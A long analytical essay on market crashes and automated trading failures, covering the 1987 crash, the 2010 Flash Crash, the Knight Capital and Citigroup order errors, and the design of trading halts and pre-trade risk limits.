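The Brady Commission's own report supplies much of the opposing case. Firms sold $4 billion of shares through DOT in program trades on Monday, and the commission had no doubt they would have sold more if the system had worked better after 2 p.m. It also estimated that the formulas required about $25 billion of sales, more than even an efficient link could have carried. One user of portfolio insurance told GAO that the firm had stopped trading on Monday because the gap between the markets left it unable to tell whether futures or shares had the right price.

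The investor George Soros made a similar point in *Brady Commission Should've Stressed Market Stability* (1988), arguing that the link between the markets did damage both while it worked and after it broke. Arbitrage only connected the markets, he said, but because sell orders could go through, they kept generating new ones until the connection broke. The resulting price gap then caused more selling.

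A rough calculation shows how much might have depended on the insurers' falling behind. With $60 billion insured, selling 20 per cent after a 10 per cent fall means selling about $1.2 billion for each 1 per cent fall. If each $1 billion of sales lowers prices by a further i per cent, the growth factor is

g = 1.2 × i

and the selling compounds when i exceeds about 0.83. Insurers actually sold about $6 billion of futures and shares on Monday. If those sales caused more than 5 of the day's 22.6 percentage points, then insurers who followed the formula in full would have set off a growing spiral. At the pace they achieved, about $0.27 billion for each 1 per cent, g would have reached 1 only if their sales had caused the entire fall. The shortfall may therefore have prevented something worse. The calculation assumes that each billion has the same effect, however, and it omits the traders who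 sold ahead of the insurers. Nor can DOT take credit for most of the shortfall, because the insurers sold mainly futures, and firms telephoned those orders to Chicago.

Regulators disagreed about whether any such spiral existed. *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) describes the "cascade theory", in which portfolio insurance and arbitrage turned a moderate decline into a crash, as perhaps the most widely held view. Staff at the futures regulator rejected it after examining the timing of individual trades. They argued in CFTC (1988) that a cascade was at most a brief realignment of prices, and a result of the general fall rather than its cause. According to Carlson, the share regulator thought portfolio insurance could have concentrated and accelerated the selling. If the futures regulator was right, a slow link between the two markets could have done little to limit the fall.

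The two days did include several different states of the link, so one can compare what shares did in each.

| Period (New York time) | State of the link | Dow |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 11:40–2:00 | Arbitrage mostly working | Fell from 2,140 to 1,950 |
| Monday 2:00–2:45 | Arbitrage slowing | Rose to about 2,000 |
| Monday 2:45–4:00 | Arbitrage scarce, futures trading | Fell to 1,738 |
| Tuesday 10:00–12:30 | DOT restricted, futures trading until 12:15 | Fell more than 200 points, to just above 1,700 |
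| Tuesday, during the futures halt | No futures trading | Rose 125 points in 45 minutes |
| Tuesday, half-hour after reopening | DOT restricted, futures trading again | Fell almost 100 points |

Shares fell both when the link worked and when it half worked. They rose while the futures market was shut, when insurers could not sell futures and no alarming futures price was on the screens. A half-broken link may be worse than a complete break, because stock traders still see the low futures prices but the trades that would correct them are hard to make. However, the futures market shut only once, soon after the Federal Reserve's promise and with company buybacks already under way, so either may explain the rise. The cause of Monday's short rally is equally unclear, because the seller of the 13 batches stopped at about the time arbitrage slowed.

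A more basic obstacle is that every arbitrage trade sells shares and buys futures. When DOT delayed one, it held back selling in New York and buying in Chicago. The records show how much each group traded, but not what prices would have been if the delayed trades had gone through. They are much stronger evidence that slow processing separated the markets than that it made the total fall larger or smaller.

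### From accidental halts to planned ones

The Brady Commission observed that the market had produced its own circuit breakers in October, including the clogged DOT system, jammed communications and improvised trading halts. It preferred designed ones to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". A planned pause would give firms time to settle debts and check who was solvent, and would give bargain hunters, who do not buy by formula, time to study prices. Investors who knew that trading could stop would also be less likely to adopt a strategy that depended on selling huge amounts at once.

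The commission insisted that trading halts cover shares, futures and options together, because halting one market alone could separate them again, as had happened in October. The exchanges did not follow this at first. WatersTechnology's *Exchanges Ignore Brady Plea For Intermarket Coordination* reported that, within two months, the NYSE had banned the use of DOT for index arbitrage whenever the Dow moved 50 points or more. The ban turned Tuesday's improvised restriction into a rule, cutting the link between the two markets while both stayed open.

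Coordinated trading halts followed the crash. In October 1997, a 350-point fall in the Dow triggered one that stopped trading in shares, options and index futures together for 30 minutes, according to the SEC's *Trading Analysis*. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* gives the current thresholds as falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the S&P 500. The exchanges also upgraded their order systems after the crash, adopting both the commission's pauses and the faster processing that Kleidon and Whaley would later favour.

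## The 2010 Flash Crash: a five-hour sale done in twenty minutes

By 2010 the printers and paper cards that had jammed the link between New York and Chicago in 1987 were gone. Computers matched buyers with sellers, and trading programs in one market reacted to prices in the other within milliseconds. On 6 May 2010, share and futures prices fell more than 5 per cent in a few minutes and had recovered most of that loss by shortly after 3 p.m. At its lowest, the Dow was down about 1,000 points, or 9 per cent, on the day.

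Staff of the CFTC and the SEC, which regulate American futures and share trading, traced the start of the Flash Crash to one large automated sale. The same trader had earlier sold the same amount of the same contract, with people entering some of the orders, and that sale had gone far more slowly. Comparing the two sales gives better evidence of the effect of running friction than anything from 1987. It gives no evidence about set-up friction, because the trader used existing connections.

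### Two sales of 75,000 contracts

The trader was a mutual fund company, which the press named as Waddell & Reed. It owned shares and wanted protection against a fall in their price, so it sold 75,000 E-minis, which are S&P 500 futures that trade only electronically. Each was then worth about $55,000, for a total of about $4.1 billion.

The comparison comes from the final report in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which the two agencies released on 30 September 2010. In the earlier sale, the company's staff entered some orders by hand over a day and left others to several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May a single algorithm handled the whole sale. The company set it to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It started at 2:32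 p.m. New York time and finished at about 2:51.

The earlier sale therefore averaged at most 250 contracts a minute, and the later one about 3,750.

### How volume set the pace

On most days, a limit of 9 per cent would have been cautious. In *The Flash Crash*, a study of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) counted an average of 98.67 contracts a second over the first three days, or about 5,920 a minute. At 9 per cent of that volume, or 533 contracts a minute, the same algorithm would have needed about two hours and twenty minutes to sell 75,000 contracts.

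Volume on the afternoon of 6 May was several times higher. *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), an account by CME Group, the owner of the Chicago exchange, lists the volume in five-minute intervals.

| New York time | E-minis traded | 9 per cent of this, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2:30–2:35 | 73,880 | 1,330 |
| 2:35–2:40 | 161,723 | 2,911 |
| 2:40–2:45 | 247,653 | 4,458 |
| 2:45–2:50 | 276,094 | 4,970 |
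| 2:50–2:55 | 205,188 | 3,693 |

The algorithm's own sales were part of the volume it measured. If a dealer bought a contract from it and resold the contract a second later, that resale counted too. Let B be the number of contracts that would have changed hands each minute anyway, and m the number of trades that follow from each contract the algorithm sells, including the first sale. Then

volume this minute = B + 0.09 × m × volume last minute

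and the growth factor g is 0.09 × m. If nobody resells, m is 1 and volume settles about 10 per cent above B. If each contract leads to five trades, volume settles 82 per cent above B. Above about eleven trades, g exceeds 1 and volume climbs every minute until something breaks the loop.

Volume in the busiest five minutes was 3.7 times that in the first five. For the algorithm to have caused that rise alone, each contract it sold would have had to lead to roughly eight trades. This is possible, but many other people had reasons to trade that afternoon. Volume in the first five minutes (the first row of the table) was two and a half times the normal rate, even though the algorithm ran for only three of them. The loop therefore probably amplified a rise in volume that was already partly under way.

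The algorithm did have a rate limit, but it loosened as trading volume rose. The design assumed that high volume meant there were plenty of buyers. In remarks reported in Euromoney's *Securities trading*, CFTC chairman Gary Gensler drew the opposite lesson, that "high trading volume is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity" (the ability to trade without moving the price much). A fixed cap on contracts per minute would not have had this flaw.

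### How far the two sales can be compared

The company took people out of the selling and dropped the price and time conditions at the same time, so comparing the two sales does not separate the effects of these changes. Separating them would require a fully automatic sale that slowed down as prices fell, or a sale in which a person entered orders without regard to price. Some of the friction in the earlier sale was human effort, but some was a software setting that the company could have kept in a fully automatic sale.

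Market conditions were also different on 6 May. By that afternoon, the Greek debt crisis had already made prices volatile and buyers scarce. The market had absorbed 75,000 contracts over five hours on another day, but that doesn't show it could have done so on 6 May. A slow sale might have pushed prices down all afternoon, though less steeply, and would have left the company's shares unprotected for longer.

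The company could not have repeated the five-hour sale if it wanted to finish that day. According to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, it meant to sell all the contracts before the market closed at 4 p.m., which left 88 minutes. Spreading them evenly would have meant selling about 850 a minute, less than a quarter of the actual pace. Comparing the two sales is far from a controlled test, but it suggests that even a seller in a hurry did not need to sell as fast as the company did on 6 May.

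### Fast traders and the missing buyers

At first the market absorbed the sales. The buyers included high-frequency traders (firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long), slower dealers, long-term investors and arbitrageurs. According to the agencies' final report, by 2:41 the high-frequency traders had bought about 3,300 more contracts than they had sold. They then sold about 2,000 contracts on balance while the algorithm was still selling. The E-mini fell about 3 per cent in the four minutes to 2:45.

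With few other buyers left, the fast traders mostly sold to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Gensler's staff called this "hot potato volume". It inflated the volume figure that the algorithm used, yet hardly any contracts reached someone who would keep them. In those 15 seconds the price dropped another 1.7 per cent.

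By 2:45:28 there were standing offers to buy fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The algorithm alone could have used them up in about 13 seconds at the pace its 9 per cent target implied.

Kirilenko and colleagues investigated whether the fast traders had behaved unusually. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked those that bought and sold throughout the day and kept their holdings small, then labelled the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. They grouped the accounts by their trading on the three previous days, so an account that behaved differently in the crash stayed in its group.

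The high-frequency traders' combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers' never exceeded 1,500, so neither group was going to hold a large part of a 75,000-contract sale. As prices fell, the second-by-second statistical relationship between holdings and price changed significantly for the market makers but not for the high-frequency traders.

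The fast traders normally tended to take the last contracts available at a price just before it moved, whereas a traditional dealer buys when others want to sell. On the three ordinary days they made 34 per cent of the sales that hit an offer to buy, but 55 per cent of such sales just before the best of those offers dropped, and only 15 per cent just after. They did much the same on 6 May. This makes little difference when new buyers arrive quickly, but on 6 May they did not. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no conclusion about cause from these patterns, because prices and holdings affect each other.

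CME Group judged the most active traders more favorably, saying that their purchases and sales were generally balanced and that they may have helped support the market. The two accounts agree on the facts. Traders who buy about as much as they sell do not themselves push the price down, but they do not absorb other traders' selling either. The crash is worrying for chains of automated actions because no program in the middle had to malfunction for it to happen.

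### The five-second pause

Many investors leave their brokers stop orders, which become orders to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. In a falling market, one stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next, so their effects compound. The Chicago exchange's computers pause trading for five seconds if the stop orders about to execute would move the E-mini's price more than 6 points. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. An auction then sets a single price at which trading restarts.

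The pause began at 2:45:28, with the E-mini at 1,056, its low for the day. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 it was close to its level before the drop. CME Group credits the pause with attracting the buyers who reversed the fall.

The algorithm's later sales offer some support for this. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, and it sold the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards, while the price was rising. Selling had not eased, so the change must have come from buyers. Investors building lasting positions had been arriving too slowly before the pause, but in the 23 minutes of the recovery they bought a net total of more than 110,000 contracts.

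A five-second pause is too short for a fund manager to decide anything, but long enough for programs to replace cancelled offers. The auction also let buyers and sellers meet at one price instead of trading at successively lower ones. However, the rule stops trading when prices are falling fastest, which is also when bargain hunters are most tempted to buy, so prices might have partly rebounded anyway. The timing makes the pause a good candidate for the cause of the turn, but a single pause on a single day is not enough evidence to be sure.

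The exchange's other limits did not stop the fall. It capped each order at 2,000 contracts, which protects against typing errors but not against a program that sends thousands of small orders. The market-wide circuit breakers would have halted trading only if the Dow had fallen 10 per cent, and it stopped just short of that.

### How the fall reached individual shares

Arbitrageurs carried the selling from Chicago to New York, as they had in 1987. This time they sold SPY, an exchange-traded fund (a fund whose units trade like shares) that tracks the S&P 500, as well as the underlying shares. Between 2:41 and the pause, the E-mini fell more than 5 per cent and SPY more than 6.

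In another paper, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this link broke. When arbitrage stops, a large seller in one market can sell only to that market's buyers, which makes the sale extremely costly. They call their evidence suggestive. *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen's article for INSEAD Knowledge, compares the early signs of a crash to the mild tremors that come before an earthquake's damaging waves, and proposes monitoring cross-market arbitrage for such signs.

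Similar gaps opened between exchanges that trade the same share. Menkveld (2017) shows that just before 3M's steep fall, its price on the BATS exchange moved well away from its price on the others. A standard statistical alarm would have detected the gap, and similar gaps appeared in the other stocks among the 31 hit hardest. As with the half-working link of 1987, the danger came from tightly connected markets losing their connection under heavy trading.

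Most shares fell about as far as the index. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), about 86 per cent of securities stayed within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. The rest fell further, many of them after the E-mini had begun to recover. Some firms had withdrawn from trading, and others had left only stub quotes, which satisfy a formal duty to quote but at absurd prices such as one cent. Ordinary customers' stop orders then executed against whatever quotes remained. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

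### Slow exchanges and late prices

The New York Stock Exchange had its own brake, which switched a share from automatic trading to a slower procedure when its price moved too fast, so that buyers had time to appear. Other exchanges kept trading at full speed, and sellers who didn't want to wait could go there, though there might be hardly any buyers. CME Group blames this mismatch for the extreme falls and gives times for three shares.

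| Share | NYSE slowed trading | Lowest price | Time of lowest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procter & Gamble | 2:45:52 | $39.37 | 2:47:15 |
| Accenture | 2:46:10 | $0.01 | 2:47:54 |
| 3M | 2:50:36 | $67.98 | 2:45:47 |

Procter & Gamble and Accenture fit the argument, since both reached their lows more than a minute after the slowdown began. By these times, however, 3M reached its low almost five minutes before the exchange slowed trading in its shares, so something else must have caused its fall. CME Group also had an interest in how the crash was explained, because it ran the futures market where the trouble had apparently begun.

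The regulators' preliminary report recorded two opinions about the slowdowns without endorsing either. Some people thought the slowdowns had driven orders to less liquid exchanges, and others thought they had attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling. Both effects could have occurred, to different degrees. The risk of diverting orders adds to the Brady Commission's case against halting one market alone. The price bands that regulators later introduced for single stocks apply on every exchange.

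A second source of friction came from a rule meant to keep exchanges connected. An exchange must normally pass an order to whichever rival has the better price, but it may stop doing so if that rival repeatedly takes more than a second to respond. Shortly before 2:40, two exchanges used this exception to stop sending orders to NYSE Arca. Arca was the main exchange for nearly all exchange-traded funds, and these funds made up about 70 per cent of the securities that fell 60 per cent or more. The cutoff may have contributed to those falls, but the funds had other weaknesses, such as dealers who could no longer hedge. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, finds more generally that the scattering of trade across venues helps explain which prices moved most.

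Some New York quotes also reached the public data feed seconds late, and firms that compared several feeds found discrepancies. Many trading systems stop automatically when their data look wrong or prices move too far, because a firm that trades on bad prices can lose a lot of money. Each pause made sense for the firm, but together the pauses removed buyers when the market most needed them. The final report concluded that data delays were not the primary cause of the crash but that doubts about the data had influenced what traders did. The Chicago exchange's pause, which stopped all trading in the E-mini at once, helped. Several other kinds of friction, which slowed or cut off some participants while the rest went on selling, may have made things worse.

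In *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, Chilton found no single factor responsible for the crash and asked for "deep breath mechanisms" that would briefly halt trading in a more standardised way.

### Was the large sale the cause?

Several people in the markets thought the agencies had blamed the wrong culprit. Eric Hunsader, whose company Nanex processes market data, told Euromoney that the mutual fund's algorithm was a red herring. He said another trader bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds, using up all ten visible levels of offers to buy. Prices of related shares and funds then had to change at once, and the burst of data overwhelmed the systems that processed it.

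Nanex also argued that the fund's algorithm never sold at whatever price was on offer, but waited for buyers to come to it. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the fund's trades and found that only half of its sell orders were limit orders, which set a minimum price. The other half were market orders, which accept the best price available. This weakens Nanex's defence of the algorithm, but doesn't rule out that somebody else's burst of selling set off the final drop.

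Kirilenko and colleagues' figures favour the official account. While the price was falling, investors reducing their positions sold 33,944 more contracts than long-term buyers took. Fast traders, market makers and above all arbitrageurs had to buy the difference. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the same period, so if the fund had waited and everyone else had traded the same way, long-term buying and selling would have roughly balanced.

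They might not have done the same, since the low prices may have attracted some of the buyers. The fund's 40,000 further sales during the recovery show that its selling alone was not enough to sink the market. It was probably a large part of what nervous traders couldn't absorb at that speed. If Hunsader is right about the last push, that was also an automated sale much faster than new buyers could arrive, so the dispute matters more for assigning blame than for judging the effect of speed.

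In April 2015 American prosecutors charged another trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from a family home in west London, with contributing to the crash by spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Sarao's program kept large sell orders a few steps above the current price and moved them whenever the price moved. The CFTC alleged that on 6 May these orders were worth up to about $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of all offers to sell.

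Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention. The plea establishes that he deceived other traders, but not how much this moved prices that day. He had spoofed on many other days without a crash. According to the CFTC, he switched the program off at about 2:40, five minutes before the low. His false orders may have scared off buyers earlier in the afternoon, leaving fewer to meet the fund's sale, but the orders were gone during the steepest part of the fall.

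## Runaway orders at Knight Capital and Citigroup

The selling algorithm in the Flash Crash did what its owner had told it to do. On 1 August 2012, however, the American broker Knight Capital sent out orders that nobody at the firm wanted, and Citigroup's London trading arm did the same on 2 May 2022. Neither failure came from a new connection between firms, so the cases offer little evidence about set-up friction. They offer much better evidence about stopping time, because regulators later reconstructed how long each error ran and which safeguards failed to stop it.

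### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router received each customer's order and sent it to exchanges as one or more smaller orders. Knight rewrote part of the router to join a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to start on 1 August. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong.

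The router still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Engineers meant to replace it with the new function. The flag that had once switched on Power Peg, a yes-or-no marker on an order, would now switch on the new function. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight, and on that server the flag still activated Power Peg. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

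Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 engineers moved the counting to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. When the flag reactivated it in 2012, it no longer stopped when an order was filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but did not send that information to the router.

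Installing the code a few servers at a time gave little protection. The exchange's programme did not begin until 1 August, so Knight could not see in the earlier stages how the servers would handle the programme's orders. The first evidence came that morning, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails between about 8:01 and the start of trading at 9:30. The emails named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

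Once trading opened, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or almost 19,000 per order. In about 45 minutes, Knight traded more than 397 million shares in 154 companies. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up over half of the volume while the price moved more than 10 per cent.

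Staff searched for the fault while the router kept sending orders. In one attempted fix, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This spread the fault, because incoming orders still carried the flag and now activated Power Peg on those servers too. Undoing the latest change is often a sensible first response to a software fault. Staff could have stopped the orders without finding the cause by disconnecting the router. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians had needed clear guidance on when to do that.

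### Why Knight's checks did not stop the orders

A rule against this kind of accident had been in force for just over a year. The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, partly because some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without passing through the broker's own systems. This was faster, but it removed an old check, so a broker might not know what customers were trading in its name. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would send $720 million of orders if nobody detected the fault for two minutes.

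The rule requires automatic checks before an order reaches the exchange. They must reject any order that would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, has an implausible price or size, or looks like a duplicate. They must count orders sent, not just trades completed, because a fast program can build up a large exposure before the results come back. Each broker sets and controls its own limits and reviews them at least once a year. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), a person may do the checking only if people handle the entire order by hand, as when a floor broker takes it by telephone, writes it on a paper ticket and trades it in person. If any electronic system helps carry out the trade, the check must be automatic.

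Knight checked for erroneous orders before they reached the router, but the fault was in the router. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a comparison would have shown a few hundred orders becoming millions. The router had a price cap, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.

The unwanted shares collected in an internal account with a limit of $2 million. Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could block an order. Its main monitoring screen gave no alarm, so someone had to watch it, and it showed positions without their limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the account growing as soon as the market opened, but it held trades from several sources and they could not quickly tell where the trades came from.

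Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### What each minute cost

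Knight's error repeated without compounding, so the damage grew roughly in proportion to the time it took to stop the orders. Each minute added an average of $148 million to the unwanted positions and $10.2 million to the eventual loss. The table uses these averages to estimate the damage if the orders had been stopped sooner.

| What ends the error | Stopping time | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
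| Automatic block at $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| Automatic block at $100 million | 41 seconds | $100 million | $7 million |
| A person, after five minutes | 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| What happened | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

An early stop would probably have saved even more than this. The attempted fix likely increased the pace, so the first minutes would have cost less than average, and small positions are easier to sell without moving the price. However, a block at $2 million might sometimes have interrupted legitimate business, because the account also held ordinary trades that Knight's systems had not yet matched to orders.

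Knight noticed the problem quickly and spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause. No person can diagnose a fault in 41 seconds, so only an automatic block or an immediate disconnection could have kept the loss small.

Most of the damage stayed with Knight. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012) that circuit breakers on individual shares and clear rules for cancelling trades had limited the wider impact. The SEC refused to cancel trades beyond what those rules allowed. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that she saw no good reason to spread the cost of Knight's mistakes across the market. The loss used up much of Knight's capital and frightened off customers and trading partners. Knight raised $400 million from investors five days later and said that the crisis would otherwise have threatened its ability to continue (Knight Capital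 Group, 2012). The software fault therefore endangered a large part of the market's trading capacity, although the failure did not spread to other firms.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup's error was a single enormous order. Two British regulators investigated it and fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. They were the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of large financial firms.

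A trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. A tool for working out the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order-entry system. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader entered 58 million in the quantity field instead of the value field. The system treated this as 58 million units of a share index, each worth more than $7,600, and created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks.

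The trader then checked the field that usually showed the basket's value, which the system calculated by multiplying the quantity by the index price. The price feed was down that morning, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true total, but the trader did not look at them.

At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 messages, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 messages about hard limits, which a trader cannot override, and 646 about soft limits. Without scrolling down, the trader clicked the button that overrode all the soft limits. One of these was a $100 million limit on the whole basket, but its message, at the bottom of the list, showed only that the system could not find the total because market data were missing. A second pop-up showed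 the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Safeguard | Value it stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on single orders (over $2 billion or 200 million shares) | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| 646 warnings that the trader could override | None | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation | None | $196 billion |
| Checks on entry to the trading system | $7 billion | $189 billion |
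| Automatic suspensions during the sale | $163 billion | $26 billion |
| The trader's cancellation | $24.6 billion | $1.4 billion, already sold |

The $189 billion that passed the entry checks went to an algorithm that split each order into small pieces to sell over the rest of the day. In just under 14 minutes it sold $1.4 billion, less than 1 per cent of what it had received. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4 per cent below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

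Traders split large orders to get a better price, but here splitting also acted as a rate limit. Unlike the 2010 algorithm, Citigroup's algorithm based its pace on each share's usual trading volume at that time of day, so its own sales could not speed it up.

The teams responsible for catching such errors did not catch this one in time. One desk, which was covering for colleagues on leave, received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on. Its staff were meanwhile calling other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team, whose software hid 226 of 234 notices of suspended orders, raised the problem by email at 9:31. The trader had already noticed a strange position at 9:07, during a different check, and cancelled the orders at 9:10:30 after several attempts. At Citigroup, unlike at Knight, most of the delay came before anyone noticed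 the error.

### Manual steps and missing links

Both errors began with manual work. At Knight, a technician forgot to copy some code, and at Citigroup, a trader typed a number in the wrong place. An automatic installation might have reached all eight of Knight's servers, and the unavailable tool might have prevented the Citigroup trader's mistake. In 2020, Citigroup's own auditors had warned that the desk's heavy reliance on manual work and spreadsheets increased the risk of errors. On this evidence, removing manual work could make mistakes less frequent, but the ones that still happen could be larger.

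Missing connections inside each firm also made the errors take longer to stop. Knight's router did not receive confirmation that orders were complete, and Knight's $2 million limit was not connected to its order flow. At Citigroup, one missing price hid the error from the trader and disabled the warning about the basket's total. The PRA criticised the firm for testing each system separately instead of following a trade through all of them. Friction between internal systems did not slow either error, and it probably made both harder to stop.

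### Limits that block and warnings that people can dismiss

Both British notices identify the main missing control as a hard limit on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The same limit in London would have rejected the whole basket before any shares were offered for sale.

A blocking limit works even if nobody is paying attention, but a dismissible warning works only if someone reads and believes it, so the stopping time still depends on that person. Citigroup had reason to doubt that its traders would heed such warnings. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed the same kind of pop-up and sent out a basket with unintended price limits. According to the PRA, the trader explained that such pop-ups appeared often because of problems with data and price limits. Auditors had also found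 that year that managers elsewhere in Citigroup's share-trading business did not monitor overrides in this system.

Although a clearer pop-up might have helped, the trader approved a short final confirmation that gave the correct remaining total, which was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. People can click through an AI agent's approval requests in the same way.

Blocking limits have weaknesses too. They stop only orders that exceed them, so Citigroup's $2 billion limit on each order let through 291 orders averaging about $670 million. The firm later cut the limit to $250 million. Limits also go out of date. Another Citigroup control suspended trading in a share after its price moved 5 per cent. Staff raised that threshold to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the 2022 error. During the error,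 the control suspended only eight orders.

People also remove checks that seem redundant. In January 2021 Citigroup staff asked to have some checks removed from the order router because an earlier system already performed them. Because of a software bug, the change also disabled the router's check for duplicate orders. That May the router sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share, more than a million in half an hour. As at Knight, the fault arose downstream of the earlier checks. The disabled check could not raise an alarm, so the exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup did.

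The case for dismissible warnings is that an unusual order may be genuine, and rejecting it may leave a client or the firm exposed to losses. Brokers objected to the Market Access Rule's check for duplicate orders for this reason, and the SEC replied that brokers could adjust the check to each customer's trading habits. Many firms set a warning at a low threshold and a block at a higher one, though they still have to decide how high the block should be.

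Firms can also make warnings harder to dismiss. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokerage industry's own regulator, recommends that staff record why they released an order after a warning and that a supervisor review the reasons. It also recommends using substitute data, such as the previous day's close, when a price is missing. Those data would have shown the Citigroup trader a basket worth $444 billion. A stricter design would reject any order whose value the system cannot calculate, but it would also halt some legitimate trading whenever a data feed fails.

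## Trading halts in the United States and China

A trading halt blocks everyone's orders at once, whereas the hard limit that Citigroup's London desk lacked would have blocked only one firm's. Exchanges add halts to markets whose links already run at full speed, so halts provide no evidence about set-up friction. But they are the longest record of what happens when people replace lost running friction with a designed pause.

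### What a halt is for

As the Brady Commission argued, a halt gives bargain hunters time to study prices. Investors can also find out why prices fell and submit orders for the auction that restarts trading. A firm with a runaway program, as Knight had, can disconnect it before it trades again. According to Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, China's securities regulator listed similar aims for its own rule: a cooling-off period, less volatility from automated program trading, and time to respond to technical emergencies.

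The economists Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein gave a theoretical argument for halts in 1991. When the market falls fast, buyers cannot tell what price they will get when they send an order. This uncertainty keeps away the buyers who would end the fall, as it kept arbitrageurs away on the afternoon of 19 October 1987. A halt followed by an auction gives them better information about the price. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a falling share market, in which people sell because they expect others to sell, to a bank run. It describes halts as the standard tool against such falls, but a poorly understood one.

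### The American rules

American share and options markets halt together when the S&P 500 falls far enough below its previous close.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | 15-minute halt, once a day | No halt |
| 13 per cent | 15-minute halt, once a day | No halt |
| 20 per cent | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

The exchanges reached these numbers by trial and error, as described in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), which they and FINRA prepared at the SEC's request. The first rule, in 1988, set the thresholds at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, then equal to 12 and 19 per cent. As the Dow rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but by 27 October that year, a 350-point fall was only 4.5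 per cent.

That afternoon the Dow reached the first threshold at 2:36. Trading resumed at 3:06, and by 3:30 the Dow had lost another 200 points and reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. Market participants largely agreed afterwards that the thresholds had been too low and too close together. They thought the prospect of an early closure might have added to the selling after the first halt. In 1998 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The fall in the Flash Crash later stopped just short of 10 per cent, so the exchanges lowered the thresholds again.

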